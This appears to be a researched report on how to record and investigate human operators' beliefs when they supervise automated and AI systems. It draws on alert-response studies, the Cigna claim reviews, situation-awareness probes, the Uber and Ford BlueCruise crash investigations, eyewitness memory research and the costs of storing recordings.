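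Most people read about four words a second. One alert in the study, about 17 words long, warned against giving a certain contrast dye to patients with poor kidney function, so reading it would take roughly four seconds. Someone who closed it in one second did not read all of it. Elias and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have recognised familiar alerts this quickly, but suspect that many of the fastest responses were habit.

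A short approval time can therefore show that the operator did not read the whole request, provided that the request had not been on the screen earlier and the clock was accurate. The operator may still have known what it said. To tell recognition from habit, an investigator would want to know how often the operator had seen the same text and whether anything in it had changed. If 50 identical requests end in "build" and the next ends in "backups", an operator who approves it in one second has probably relied on recognition and missed the difference.

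A long response time is weaker evidence than a short one, because the operator may have been distracted. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what primary care doctors did after opening 616 alerts that did not interrupt their work. The doctors went straight to the patient's record after about a third of the alerts. The other alerts stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds, which is long enough to read a short message but doesn't show that the doctors read it. Some probably read the alert and decided that it needed no action. The log of opened records is stronger evidence, because a doctor who goes from an alert to the right patient's file has almost certainly understood which patient it concerned.

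### The 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna faced public controversy over how little time its doctors spent reviewing claims. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's PxDx system flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and that the company's doctors then signed the denials in batches. Internal documents indicated that they had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to do 50 claims.

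Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a court filing quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, it said the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx worked. In its formal answer to the patients' complaint, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation about the 1.2 seconds and the claim that PxDx was an "algorithm". It admitted using PxDx to facilitate payments and to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

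If the average is correct, the doctors could not have read each patient's file. However, the average is the total time for the batches divided by the number of claims, so it doesn't show how long any particular claim was on a screen. It also doesn't rule out that a doctor had studied the matching rules beforehand and agreed with them. Such a doctor would have had a belief about the rules, but hardly one about the individual patient.

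In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The insurance plan promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court held that a process in which an algorithm decides and the director "pushes the button" conflicts with that promise. It also reasoned that, on the patients' allegations, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot even oversee the algorithm. At that stage the court had to treat those allegations as true, so it did not establish how the doctors actually worked. The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

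Records of how Cigna processed each claim affected the outcome for three of the patients. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produced a separate letter and that these patients' claims had none. The patients offered no evidence to the contrary, and the court dismissed their legal claims about the use of PxDx.

Software can also easily record whether the doctor opened the patient's file, which is central to the dispute. This log would be better evidence of review than any average time. It would not show that the doctor had read the file, but a record that nobody opened it would be strong evidence that nobody read it.

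### Recovering reasoning from the log alone

The case for logging operators' actions assumes that an outsider can infer their reasoning from those actions. Dou, Jeong and colleagues tested this assumption in *Recovering Reasoning Process From User Interactions* (2009). They asked ten experienced financial analysts to search for fraud among 300 invented bank transfers, using a program that displays transfers as linked charts. Each analyst worked for 20 minutes while explaining their thinking aloud. The researchers transcribed the screen and speech recordings and used the transcript as the correct account of the analysts' reasoning.

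Four students then tried to reconstruct each analyst's reasoning from the log of interactions alone, without the recordings. They knew the program but had no training in fraud detection. Two other programs displayed the log as a timeline and a set of charts. For each analyst, the students wrote down the findings (the points where the analyst reached a decision), the strategies (what the analyst was looking for) and the methods (the steps the analyst took).

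| | Share of the analysts' reasoning that the students recovered | Accuracy once false detections count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 79% | 76% |
| Strategies | 60% | 55% |
| Methods | 60% | 58% |

These results are encouraging for people who spent about 13 minutes studying each log, excluding time spent writing notes. The grading of strategies was also strict. A student who identified four of the five keywords an analyst was checking got no credit. The figure for strategies rises to 71 percent if such answers get half marks.

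But the highest figure is the least useful for investigating a misreading. The students got credit for a finding if they noticed that the analyst had made a decision, even if they could not tell whether the analyst had judged the transfer suspicious or innocent. An equivalent result in the Austin case would show that the remote agent had made a decision about the bus, but not what they had decided. The students also learned to look for an unusual clue, the gaps left in the log when analysts wrote their discoveries on a sheet of paper. An operator who approves requests in a steady rhythm leaves no such gaps.

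The students did badly, however, at recovering the methods of two analysts who had worked mainly from spikes in a chart of transfers over time. They could not see those spikes, because the log recorded the analysts' actions but not what was on their screens. Dou and colleagues found that this caused the most consistent errors, and proposed linking the log to video of the screen. This is good evidence for storing the interface state alongside the operator's actions.

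The experiment did not test whether the students could recognise a false belief about the software. Recognising one may be harder than recovering a strategy, because the actions of someone who has misunderstood a system can look sensible. But operators of AI systems type many of their instructions in ordinary language, which gives an investigator far more evidence than clicks on a chart.

Later researchers found that analysts remembered poorly how they had reached their own conclusions, but recalled more when they saw a visual display of their logged actions. So a log may be most useful when the investigator can go through it with the operator. More recently, researchers have used machine learning to connect analysts' logged actions with their decisions. This may help to find unusual cases in a large set of logs, but correctly predicting that someone will approve a transfer does not show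 why they approved it.

### Reason codes and written reasons

A more direct approach is to make operators give a reason before they can continue, from a menu of reason codes or in their own words. At Duke, hospital alerts that required a typed or menu response stayed open for a median of 7.1 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for alerts that clinicians could accept with one click. Some of the difference is the time it takes to type or choose, and the alerts that required a response may also have concerned more serious matters.

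The effect can fade quickly. During the study, Duke introduced an alert that appeared when an outpatient had uncontrolled blood pressure and required the clinician to explain their intended response. The median response time was ten seconds in the first two months. It fell to six in the third month and stayed there. The clinicians may have learned the menu and given honest answers faster, or they may have found an option that always worked. The times alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

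People are more likely to dismiss a prompt by habit when it appears often. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* examined 66,049 alerts from two hospitals in Singapore to measure how often doctors did this. The alert appeared every time a doctor opened the record of a patient who had had a urinary catheter for a long time, and it prompted the doctor for a reason to keep or remove the catheter. The developer Simon Willison wrote of coding agents in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that constantly clicking "OK" would not produce safe behaviour.

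To help detect when operators are choosing reasons out of habit, the software can record the order of the menu and any option it had preselected. If an operator chose the first option 49 times out of 50, that choice is little evidence about any one request. Changing the order occasionally would show whether the operator was choosing the option for its wording or its position.

Free text is harder to enter without thinking than a menu choice, and it can reveal a misreading that the menu's designers didn't anticipate. An operator who writes "only temp files" next to a request that includes the backups has recorded what they believed the request covered. But people under pressure also type "ok" or paste the sentence they used last time.

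Codes are most valuable when they can be checked against another record. "I checked the file list" is a useful option because the log also shows whether the operator opened the list, whereas no record could contradict "approved as appropriate". The designer also has to consider which choice takes more effort. If the system requires a reason only for refusals, a tired operator can avoid the form by approving, and the logged approvals will partly reflect that. For rare and irreversible actions, it makes sense to ask for a short written reason whether the operator approves or refuses. An operator who has just stopped a system in an emergency shouldn't have to fill in anything until it is safe to do so.

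## Asking operators what they believe and recording where they look

An operator who only watches an agent gives no written reasons, so someone has to ask what the operator believes about the system. A probe is a short question about these beliefs, put to operators during or after work. Human factors researchers have used probes for decades, mostly in simulators.

### Freezing the task

Mica Endsley, who described the three levels of situation awareness, also developed the best-known probing method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). A session runs as follows:

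1. Experts list what an operator needs to know to do the job, and turn the list into questions.
2. The operator works in a simulator without knowing when an interruption will come.
3. At a random moment, the researcher freezes the simulation and blanks the displays.
4. The operator answers from memory. The questions cover perception, comprehension and prediction.
5. The simulation resumes from the same point.
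6. The researcher scores the answers against the simulator's data or the answers of experts who had full information.

The displays go blank because the operator could otherwise look up the answers. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, the questions should be clear, concern only what matters to the operator's awareness, and have answers that are easy to mark right or wrong. For someone supervising a coding agent, they might look like this:

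| Level | Question | Record that supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which folders has the agent changed in the last five minutes? | File changes in the action log |
| Comprehension | Why has the agent stopped? | The agent's status and any pending request |
| Prediction | What will the agent do if the next test fails? | What it does when a test fails |

The prediction question is harder to score for a language model than for an aircraft, because the agent might respond differently on another run. A researcher could restart the agent 20 times from the same saved point and accept any operator's answer that matches a common result.

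SAGAT is difficult to use in real traffic because nobody can safely freeze the scene. But a coding agent can usually pause between steps without harm, so a company could use the method on live work. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a similar method in a military training exercise, where a questionnaire popped up on each staff member's monitor at two fixed times a day, after which the exercise resumed. Fixed times are easier to organise, but people can prepare for them by checking their screens just beforehand.

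### Asking during live work

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), operators keep working with their displays on. A signal alerts the operator that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts the question when they have a moment. The software then shows the question, times the answer and checks whether it is right. The delay before accepting gives some indication of how busy the operator was.

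Response time matters because the operator can look up the answer. Suppose the question is "Is any job still running?" and two operators correctly answer "yes", one after 1.5 seconds and the other after nine. The faster operator probably knew, but the slower one may have believed everything had stopped until the question prompted them to open the task list. If so, the probe corrected the misreading, and the log would contain only a right answer. Recording which panels the operator opened before answering would help reveal this.

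### How well the two methods work

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared the methods by their sensitivity, the share of studies in which a method detected a difference the researchers had expected, such as between a good display and a poor one. SAGAT's sensitivity was 94 percent in the 64 studies that used it as intended and 85.5 percent across all 152 studies. SPAM's was 64 percent.

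SAGAT also seems to disturb the work less than SPAM, even though it stops the work altogether. Endsley found that SPAM had worsened performance or workload in six of the 15 studies that used it, whereas none of the 11 studies that examined this effect for SAGAT had found any harm. With only 11 studies, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about a quarter. SPAM is also less suited to studying misreadings, because operators can postpone a question until they are less busy, so the answers come disproportionately from calm moments.

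Unchanged performance doesn't show that the operator's beliefs stayed the same, because a question about running jobs may prompt the operator to think about them. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, treats this as unresolved. It also notes that all the evidence it found for SAGAT's validity comes from reviews by Endsley, although these cover more than 200 studies by many researchers.

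*Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) criticised Endsley's analysis of the link between awareness and performance for selecting results by statistical significance. A small study often reaches significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect, so selecting only significant results makes the link look stronger than it is. In a separate analysis, Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) combined 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness scores and performance, which means awareness accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which covers 87 studies, describes the association as moderate.

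Even when operators' answers correlate only weakly with results, they are useful to an investigator, who wants to know what the operator believed whether or not it affected the result. But the weak correlation means that a bad result is poor evidence of a false belief. Many operators who misunderstand a system still get good results, and some who understand it well fail.

### Read-back, prediction and confidence

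Full SAGAT sessions take preparation, so most companies would probably choose something simpler. They could borrow the read-back from aviation, where pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instruction so that the controller can catch a mistake. Before an operator approves an action, they would be asked to type what the AI system is about to do. If operator 12 had typed "clear the build folder", it would have been obvious before the deletion that they had not mentioned the backups.

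The operator has to answer in their own words. Some software requires people to type the name of the thing they are deleting, which shows that they saw the name but not that they know what the thing contains. Typing a sentence takes ten seconds or more, so requiring one is reasonable for deleting a database but not for every command.

In a prediction prompt, the operator predicts what the system will do next, and the software can check the answer against the action log. With four options, a quarter of pure guesses will be right. If operators choose correctly 70 percent of the time, only about 60 percent actually knew the answer, assuming the others guessed evenly among the options. Prediction prompts are particularly useful for finding misreadings because a wrong answer is often a record of a false belief about the system.

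Confidence ratings are easy to collect but unreliable by themselves. *Measuring Situation Awareness* concludes that when people rate their own awareness, they mainly report how confident they feel. In one study it covers, people who rated their awareness highly were more confident than others but gave less accurate answers. Ratings are more useful when operators also answer a question whose answer can be checked. For example, an operator who wrongly says that nothing is running has misread the system if they are 95 percent sure, but is guessing if they are 50 percent sure.

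All these prompts can change what the operator does next. That may improve safety, but the log has to include the prompts, or an investigator may credit the operator with an idea that came from a prompt.

### The odds of asking at the right moment

Suppose a company asks each operator one question at a random moment in an eight-hour shift. If an accident happens, the chance that the question fell in the minute before it is 1 in 480, or about 0.2 percent. Asking every two minutes would raise the chance to 50 percent, but 240 questions of ten seconds each would take up 40 minutes of the shift, and operators would soon be answering out of habit.

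Random probes are much better for measuring how common a misunderstanding is. With 200 operators, one ten-second question per shift takes about 33 minutes a day in total. If 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, the true share is probably between 6 and 14 percent. After 20 working days and 4,000 answers, the uncertainty falls to about one percentage point either way, or somewhat more because the same people keep answering.

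An investigator could use this figure much as the French investigators used the thirteen earlier Airbus flights. If 40 percent of operators think "paused" means all work has stopped, that belief is a credible explanation for an accident involving the label, though the figure doesn't establish what the operator involved believed that day. If only 1 percent think so, the investigator needs stronger evidence from the individual log.

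Accidents are more likely to have a recorded answer if the questions come at risky moments. If the software asks the operator for a prediction before one in 50 irreversible approvals, an accident that starts with such an approval has a 2 percent chance of having a prediction on record. That is still low, but it is nearly ten times the chance with questions asked at random times.

### Eye tracking

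An eye tracker collects evidence continuously without questioning the operator. The most common kind shines infrared light at the eyes, films the pupil and the reflection on the eye's surface, and calculates the direction of gaze from their positions. After calibration, it can match that direction to a point on the screen. An error of one degree is about a centimetre at normal viewing distance, so the tracker can usually identify the panel someone is reading, but often not the line. The log must also include the interface state so that an investigator can tell what was displayed at that point.

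Gaze data are mainly evidence of what operators noticed. Someone can look straight at the word "paused" and still misunderstand it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that eye tracking covers only the perception level of situation awareness, and that workload and emotion also affect the measurements. Ten of the studies it covers compared eye measurements with scores from SAGAT or a variant, and only four found a significant correlation.

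In-car cameras track gaze less precisely than screen-based eye trackers, but investigators have used these cameras after fatal crashes. Using them on employees is also subject to legal limits on workplace monitoring.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design relied on the operator to brake in an emergency.

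Video from a camera inside the car shows the operator looking towards the bottom of the centre console for an extended period. She looked back at the road about one second before impact and began steering 0.02 seconds before it. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been interacting with the car's interface, which ran on a tablet.

NTSB investigators compared what she told them with other records. The tablet's data showed that she had not interacted with it around the time of the crash. Records from streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58. The board concluded that she had put her phone at the bottom of the console and that it had distracted her throughout the trip.

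The conclusion depended on all three records. A downward look alone might have fitted her account, and a streaming record shows that a programme was playing but not that anyone was watching it. The tablet's data contradicted her explanation, which is a good reason to log an interface even when the operator does nothing with it.

Her beliefs about the car are harder to establish. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the board called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. She may have believed that the car would brake for a pedestrian, or known that it might not and thought the risk was small, and the video is consistent with either explanation. Uber said that its managers checked such videos at random, but it could not document how often. More frequent checks might have revealed any habit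 of looking away before it contributed to a death.

### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise system steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Three people died. A camera on the steering column estimated where each driver was looking, and the car stored five readings a second for the five seconds before impact.

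The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) gives this sequence for the San Antonio driver:

| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen, which displayed navigation directions | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
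| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The Ford's driver looked at the road for one second out of five, yet the software rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It would alert a driver only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the timer. If the Ford had stored only the software's ratings and not where the driver looked, investigators would have had a record that he was attentive.

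The car had also sent Ford some data, including records of two alerts telling the driver to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The board used these alerts and the driver's final glances to estimate that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He would have exceeded the limit set by Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, which requires systems to detect repeated glances away from the road that total ten seconds within 30.

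The Philadelphia data were more misleading. The software recorded the driver as looking at the windshield for the full five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. But the one photograph the car saved, taken two seconds before impact, shows her left hand near the top of the steering wheel, holding a dark object that looks like a phone. NTSB investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held there. The software consistently classified his gaze as "Front Windshield".

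This explains how she could have used a phone without an alert, but the evidence that she did is indirect. Investigators could not examine the phone, and call records showed no conversation or text at the time. The board also estimated that her blood alcohol was well above the legal limit, so she may instead have been looking at the road and reacted too slowly.

Even a perfect record of where operators looked would not prove what they noticed. The board cites laboratory research in which people watched very short clips of driving. When only 1 percent of the clips contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. Few drivers on a quiet highway at night expect a stopped car, so they could miss one even while looking at the road.

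The board attributed both drivers' distraction partly to overreliance on the automation. For San Antonio, the data are stronger evidence of distraction than of overreliance, since people also look at navigation screens in cars without automation. Comparing these glances with the driver's glances during manual driving would help, but the camera's module stored data only when BlueCruise was on.

The board also thought that he understood the system's limitations, partly because he had driven the car more than 11,000 miles. But above 65 mph, the cruise control was designed not to slow down for a vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving, and the owner's manual did not specifically mention this. He could have driven all those miles believing that the car would brake for a stopped vehicle. Asking a few hundred BlueCruise owners a single question would show how common that belief is.

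The board recommended that regulators require cars with such systems to record driver alerts, faults and refused attempts to activate the automation. UN Regulation 157 does not require a record of refused attempts. In Philadelphia, the software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the data do not show whether the driver received it. According to the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ, Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations.

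### Interviews and memory

The San Antonio driver told police at the scene, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." About two weeks later, he told Ford that he did not recall any alerts and had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may not have noticed the two alerts, or he may have noticed them and forgotten. He also had obvious reasons to present himself as attentive. He later declined, through his lawyer, to speak to the NTSB. If someone had asked him about alerts that night, forgetting would have been less likely to affect his answer.

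Knowing the outcome can also change what people remember having believed. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested this in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975). Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the probability of various outcomes, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For events they thought had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. An operator who knows the backups are gone may similarly remember having doubted the request.

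A replay can bring back details that the operator would not otherwise mention, as it did for the analysts who saw their logged actions. But people can also mistake what they saw in a recording for what they saw at the time. In *Can Fabricated Evidence Induce False Eyewitness Testimony?* (2010), Kimberley Wade, Sarah Green and Robert Nash had people do a gambling task beside a partner, then falsely told them that the partner had cheated. Those who also saw a doctored video of the cheating were about three times as likely as the others to sign a statement that they had witnessed it.

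If a replay mistakenly includes a warning that never appeared, the operator may "remember" ignoring it. They could also "remember" taking an action that the log wrongly attributes to them. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated something similar in 2005 by asking people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly swapping the pictures. Most swaps went unnoticed, and people gave reasons for choices they had not made.

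The wording of a question can also affect what people report. For *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and others when they "smashed into" each other. A week later, 14 percent of the "hit" group and 32 percent of the "smashed into" group said they had seen broken glass, though there was none in the film. Asking an operator "Did you see the warning?" carries a similar risk, because the question implies that there was one.

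An investigator should take a first account before the operator sees the replay or hears what the log contains. Neither can then have influenced that account, but giving it may not protect the operator's memory from later influence. In *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility* (2009), Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich found that people who had just recalled a television episode were more likely to repeat false details they heard afterwards than people who had not. The first account therefore has to be a recording or a signed text, kept separate from anything the operator says later.

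A practical order for the interview is:

1. As soon as it is safe, ask the operator to describe what happened in their own words, and record the answer.
2. Ask open questions about belief, such as "What did you think the system was doing?" and "What did you expect it to do next?"
3. Check the replay against real screenshots, and confirm that the logged actions were the operator's own.
4. Play it from the operator's point of view, pausing before each decision to ask what they remember thinking.
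5. Record any new or changed statements separately, with the point in the replay that prompted them.

An operator can change their account without being dishonest. Suppose operator 12 first says, "I thought it was only clearing build," and then, after watching a replay with the folder list expanded, says, "I suppose I knew backups was in there." Suppose the log also shows that the operator never opened that list before approving the request. The second statement probably comes from the replay, so the investigator should give more weight to the first.

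## What the recording costs, how long to keep it and how to protect it

An investigator can replay a session to an operator only if the company still has the recording. Storing recordings is fairly cheap, but the people who build the recording system and secure and review the recordings cost much more. Recordings are weaker evidence if the company could have altered them.

### A storage estimate

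Suppose a company has 200 operators who each work 250 eight-hour shifts a year, or 50,000 in total. Their screens show mostly text, so a readable video needs about 1 megabit per second. A screenshot takes 200 KB, and the recorder saves one every four seconds. The interface generates 50 events a minute, such as scrolls and new text, at about 1 KB each.

| Method | One shift | One year, all operators | Yearly storage bill |
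|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 3.6 GB | 180 TB | $15,000 |
| Screenshots | 1.44 GB | 72 TB | $6,000 |
| Interface events | 24 MB | 1.2 TB | $100 |

The bill is based on always storing the latest 12 months of recordings at $6.95 per terabyte a month, the price that Backblaze, an American storage company, introduced in May 2026. The video would cost about $17,300 at the $7.99 that its competitor Wasabi (2026) has charged since July. Backblaze advertises that it is often one-fifth the price of providers such as Amazon once fees are included, so a company tied to a large provider might pay around $75,000, which is still only $375 per operator.

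Archive storage is much cheaper. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges about $1 per terabyte a month for its slowest tier, which would cut the cost of storing the video to about $2,200 a year. But according to AWS's *Amazon S3* price page, Amazon bills every archived file for at least 180 days, so the tier saves little on recordings the company deletes after a month. Amazon also adds 40 KB of index data to each file. A recorder that saved every interface event as a separate file would create 1.2 billion files a year, with 48 TB of index data for 1.2 TB of events. Packing each shift's events into one file avoids this.

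Transferring the data out can cost more than storing it. At Amazon's rate of $0.09 per gigabyte from Ireland, sending an outside investigator the full 180 TB would cost up to $16,200. The French host Clever Cloud now charges €10 per terabyte for transfers as well as for storage (Guillemet, 2026, *Cellar*), so the same transfer would cost €1,800. Most investigations need far less data, and a month of one operator's video would cost about $7 to transfer at Amazon's rate.

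A company planning for five years should not count on falling storage prices. Backblaze's previous price was $6, and Wasabi blames its increase partly on hardware and energy costs. Kovar (2026) reports in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* that the storage maker NetApp raised prices for its hard-drive systems by up to 40 percent in the autumn of 2026.

### The costs that storage leaves out

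Someone has to build the recorder, update it whenever the interface changes, and check its replays against real screenshots. If that takes half the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, the company spends $100,000 on it, more than six times the Backblaze bill for video.

Reviewing the recordings can cost even more. Watching 1 percent of the shifts at normal speed would take 4,000 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. Reviewers who search the interface events first and watch only the relevant minutes would need a small fraction of that time.

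The recordings will contain customers' details and probably some passwords, so the company has to encrypt them and control who can open them. Software can blur fields it recognises, but a person should check the result before a recording leaves the company. A court may also order the company to search the recordings and hand some over, and lawyers would have to review them first.

Aviation has similar hidden costs. The *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Interim Report* (2025), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, puts recorder hardware for light aircraft at $3,000 to $60,000. According to the report, operators may also need software, readout tools, analysis services or a dedicated employee to use the data routinely.

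### The argument over cockpit image recorders

American safety investigators and the FAA have argued since 2000 about whether this kind of recording is worth its price. According to the NTSB's *Require Image Recorders*, the board wanted aircraft that already carried voice and flight data recorders to have a colour image recorder as well. It was to view the whole cockpit, hold at least two hours of recording, and capture enough detail to show every control position and display selection. For smaller turbine aircraft without the traditional recorders, the board proposed a single image recorder and estimated its cost at less than $8,000 installed.

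The technology worked reasonably well in a trial on an FAA aircraft, where the board derived more than 50 flight parameters from the pictures alone. Manufacturers objected that a recorder does not prevent the accident it records. In AIN's *Safety Board considers cockpit image recorder recommendation* (2006), their trade association said that more than 18,000 aircraft would be eligible and that owners would do better to buy equipment that directly improved safety. Even at the board's price, 18,000 recorders would have cost up to $144 million.

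The FAA's figures were higher. When the board asked in 2013 for recorders on all turbine aircraft, the agency estimated the cost at about $20,000 per aircraft and $180 million in total, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. American agencies generally have to show that a costly rule's benefits exceed its costs, but the FAA replied that it had "no way of estimating the number of lives that could be saved".

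The board accepted in 2016 that the benefits of recorders were hard to identify, because "the absence of one will never cause an accident". It wanted the FAA to count the dangers that only recorder data would reveal. For example, data from recorders on a Cessna Caravan that crashed near Moscow in 2005 confirmed that the published minimum speeds for icy conditions were too low. Investigators of earlier Caravan crashes did not have such data, and some later realised that their conclusions had been incomplete.

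A break-even figure would have helped, even without a forecast. The $180 million is worth nearly $250 million in 2025 money, and the US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $13.7 million in 2024. At those values, and leaving aside maintenance, the recorders would pay for themselves if what investigators learned from them prevented about 18 deaths over the life of the equipment. That seems achievable for a fleet of about 9,000 aircraft, though nobody can prove it in advance.

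Privacy has been a bigger obstacle than cost to requiring image recorders in airliner cockpits. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A03-08* (2026) notes that no major aviation authority requires them on large airliners, and that the FAA has cited pilot privacy, data security and cost as reasons. The Canadian board closed its 23-year-old recommendation in March 2026 because it thought further progress was unlikely, but it still believes the recorders would substantially improve investigations.

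An AI company can do the same break-even calculation. If the half-time engineer and video storage cost $115,000 a year and an average mistake costs $5,000, the recordings have to help prevent 23 mistakes a year, or about one for every 2,200 shifts. The company can also test the benefit in a way the FAA could not, by changing a confusing prompt and checking whether wrong approvals fall.

### Recording less

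A rolling buffer reduces storage the most. Keeping only the latest 21 shifts of video for all 200 operators, about a month of work, takes 15 TB and costs about $1,300 a year. This saves nearly $14,000, which is small compared with an engineer's salary, so the stronger reasons for a buffer are that it exposes less private material and leaves less to search.

Different records can have buffers of different lengths. An NTSB presentation describes a helicopter recorder that kept four hours of cockpit images and sound but 300 hours of position and flight data. The AI company could keep video for 21 shifts and interface events for five years, which would take 6 TB and cost about $500 a year.

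A trigger makes the recorder save part of the buffer permanently. Useful triggers include a stop, a takeover, an irreversible action, a customer complaint, and a button operators can press to save the last few minutes. If two triggers per shift each save 15 minutes of video, the clips total about 11 TB a year.

The company could also record full video only while an agent has the power to delete data or move money. Recording has to start when the agent receives that power, because an operator may form the false belief well before giving the approval.

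Triggers save recordings of unusual moments, so a company that keeps only those recordings cannot tell what normal work looks like. Suppose the operator left the folder list closed in every saved clip of a bad deletion. The closed list may not be the cause, because operators may also leave it closed in 95 percent of harmless deletions. Keeping a random 2 percent of shifts as well, about 3.6 TB a year, would let the company compare bad deletions with harmless ones. The software has to choose those shifts beforehand, or reviewers may favour the interesting ones.

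### When nobody notices in time

A misreading is particularly hard to catch with a trigger because the operator thinks everything is normal. In July 2017, the crew of an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco mistook a taxiway with several aircraft on it for the runway. They descended below 100 feet before starting to climb away. By the time company officials learned how serious the incident was, the voice recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach.

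The NTSB (2024) had found 33 other events in which the recording was lost, either because people were slow to recognise a serious incident or because the aircraft flew on for more than two hours. At least 14 more investigations had the same problem between 2018 and January 2024. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) now requires a longer recording buffer on new aircraft.

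Fitting a 25-hour recorder to an existing aircraft costs more than including one in a new aircraft. The FAA estimated that the longer recorder would add up to about $5,209 to the price of a new aircraft, according to AVweb's *FAA Sets 25-hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Standard for New Aircraft*. For existing aircraft it assumed $25,000 each, or about $582 million for 23,273 aircraft, as PolicyRisk's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* reports. The FAA had counted 29,561 aircraft in an earlier draft, while the NTSB estimated that its own proposal covered about 13,500. At $25,000 each, refitting those 13,500 would have cost about $338 million. Congress has still required many operators to refit their aircraft by 2030.

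Even 25 hours would be far too short for much office work. Suppose an invoice-checking model reads the wrong column, and the operator misunderstands its summary and approves the payment. An accountant finds the error 60 working days later. No trigger fired, because the approval looked routine, and the 21-shift buffer had discarded the video almost two months earlier.

The company should therefore set the length of the buffer by how long its past mistakes took to be discovered. If 90 percent were discovered within 60 shifts, a 60-shift buffer would take 43 TB and cost about $3,600 a year. For the remaining 10 percent, it can keep one screenshot from each approval for much longer. At 100 approvals per shift, these screenshots take up only 1 TB a year. They would show the accountant which summary the operator had on screen, but not what the operator had opened earlier.

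### How long to keep each record

The EU requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for many disputes. The former subpostmaster at Apex Corner needed data from 2008 for an appeal in 2023. In the Cigna case, the parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026 about a system the company used in 2022.

The company that supplies the AI model may keep its own copy of prompts and replies, but usually not for long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept them for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. They recommend keeping complete logs for a default period that the developer can extend if an incident needs investigation.

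Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which the provider by default stores nothing except what the law requires. These agreements protect confidential material, so a hospital or law firm may have good reason to want one. But the customer then has to keep its own log, because an investigator won't be able to get one from the provider.

| Records available | What nobody can establish later |
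|---|---|
| The provider's 30-day copy only | What the model replied, if the mistake surfaces at the end of the quarter |
| The customer's log, under a zero-retention agreement | Whether that log matches what the model received and sent |
| No log anywhere, under a zero-retention agreement | The wording of the question and the answer, except from memory |
| Interface events for five years, video for 21 shifts | After a month, whether another window covered a warning |
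| Text that the company redacted before storing it | Whether the operator misread one of the missing words |

Redaction can hide evidence. If software had replaced folder names with black bars in operator 12's log, nobody could tell that the word "backups" was missing from the request. It is safer to encrypt the stored original and redact only the copies that people receive.

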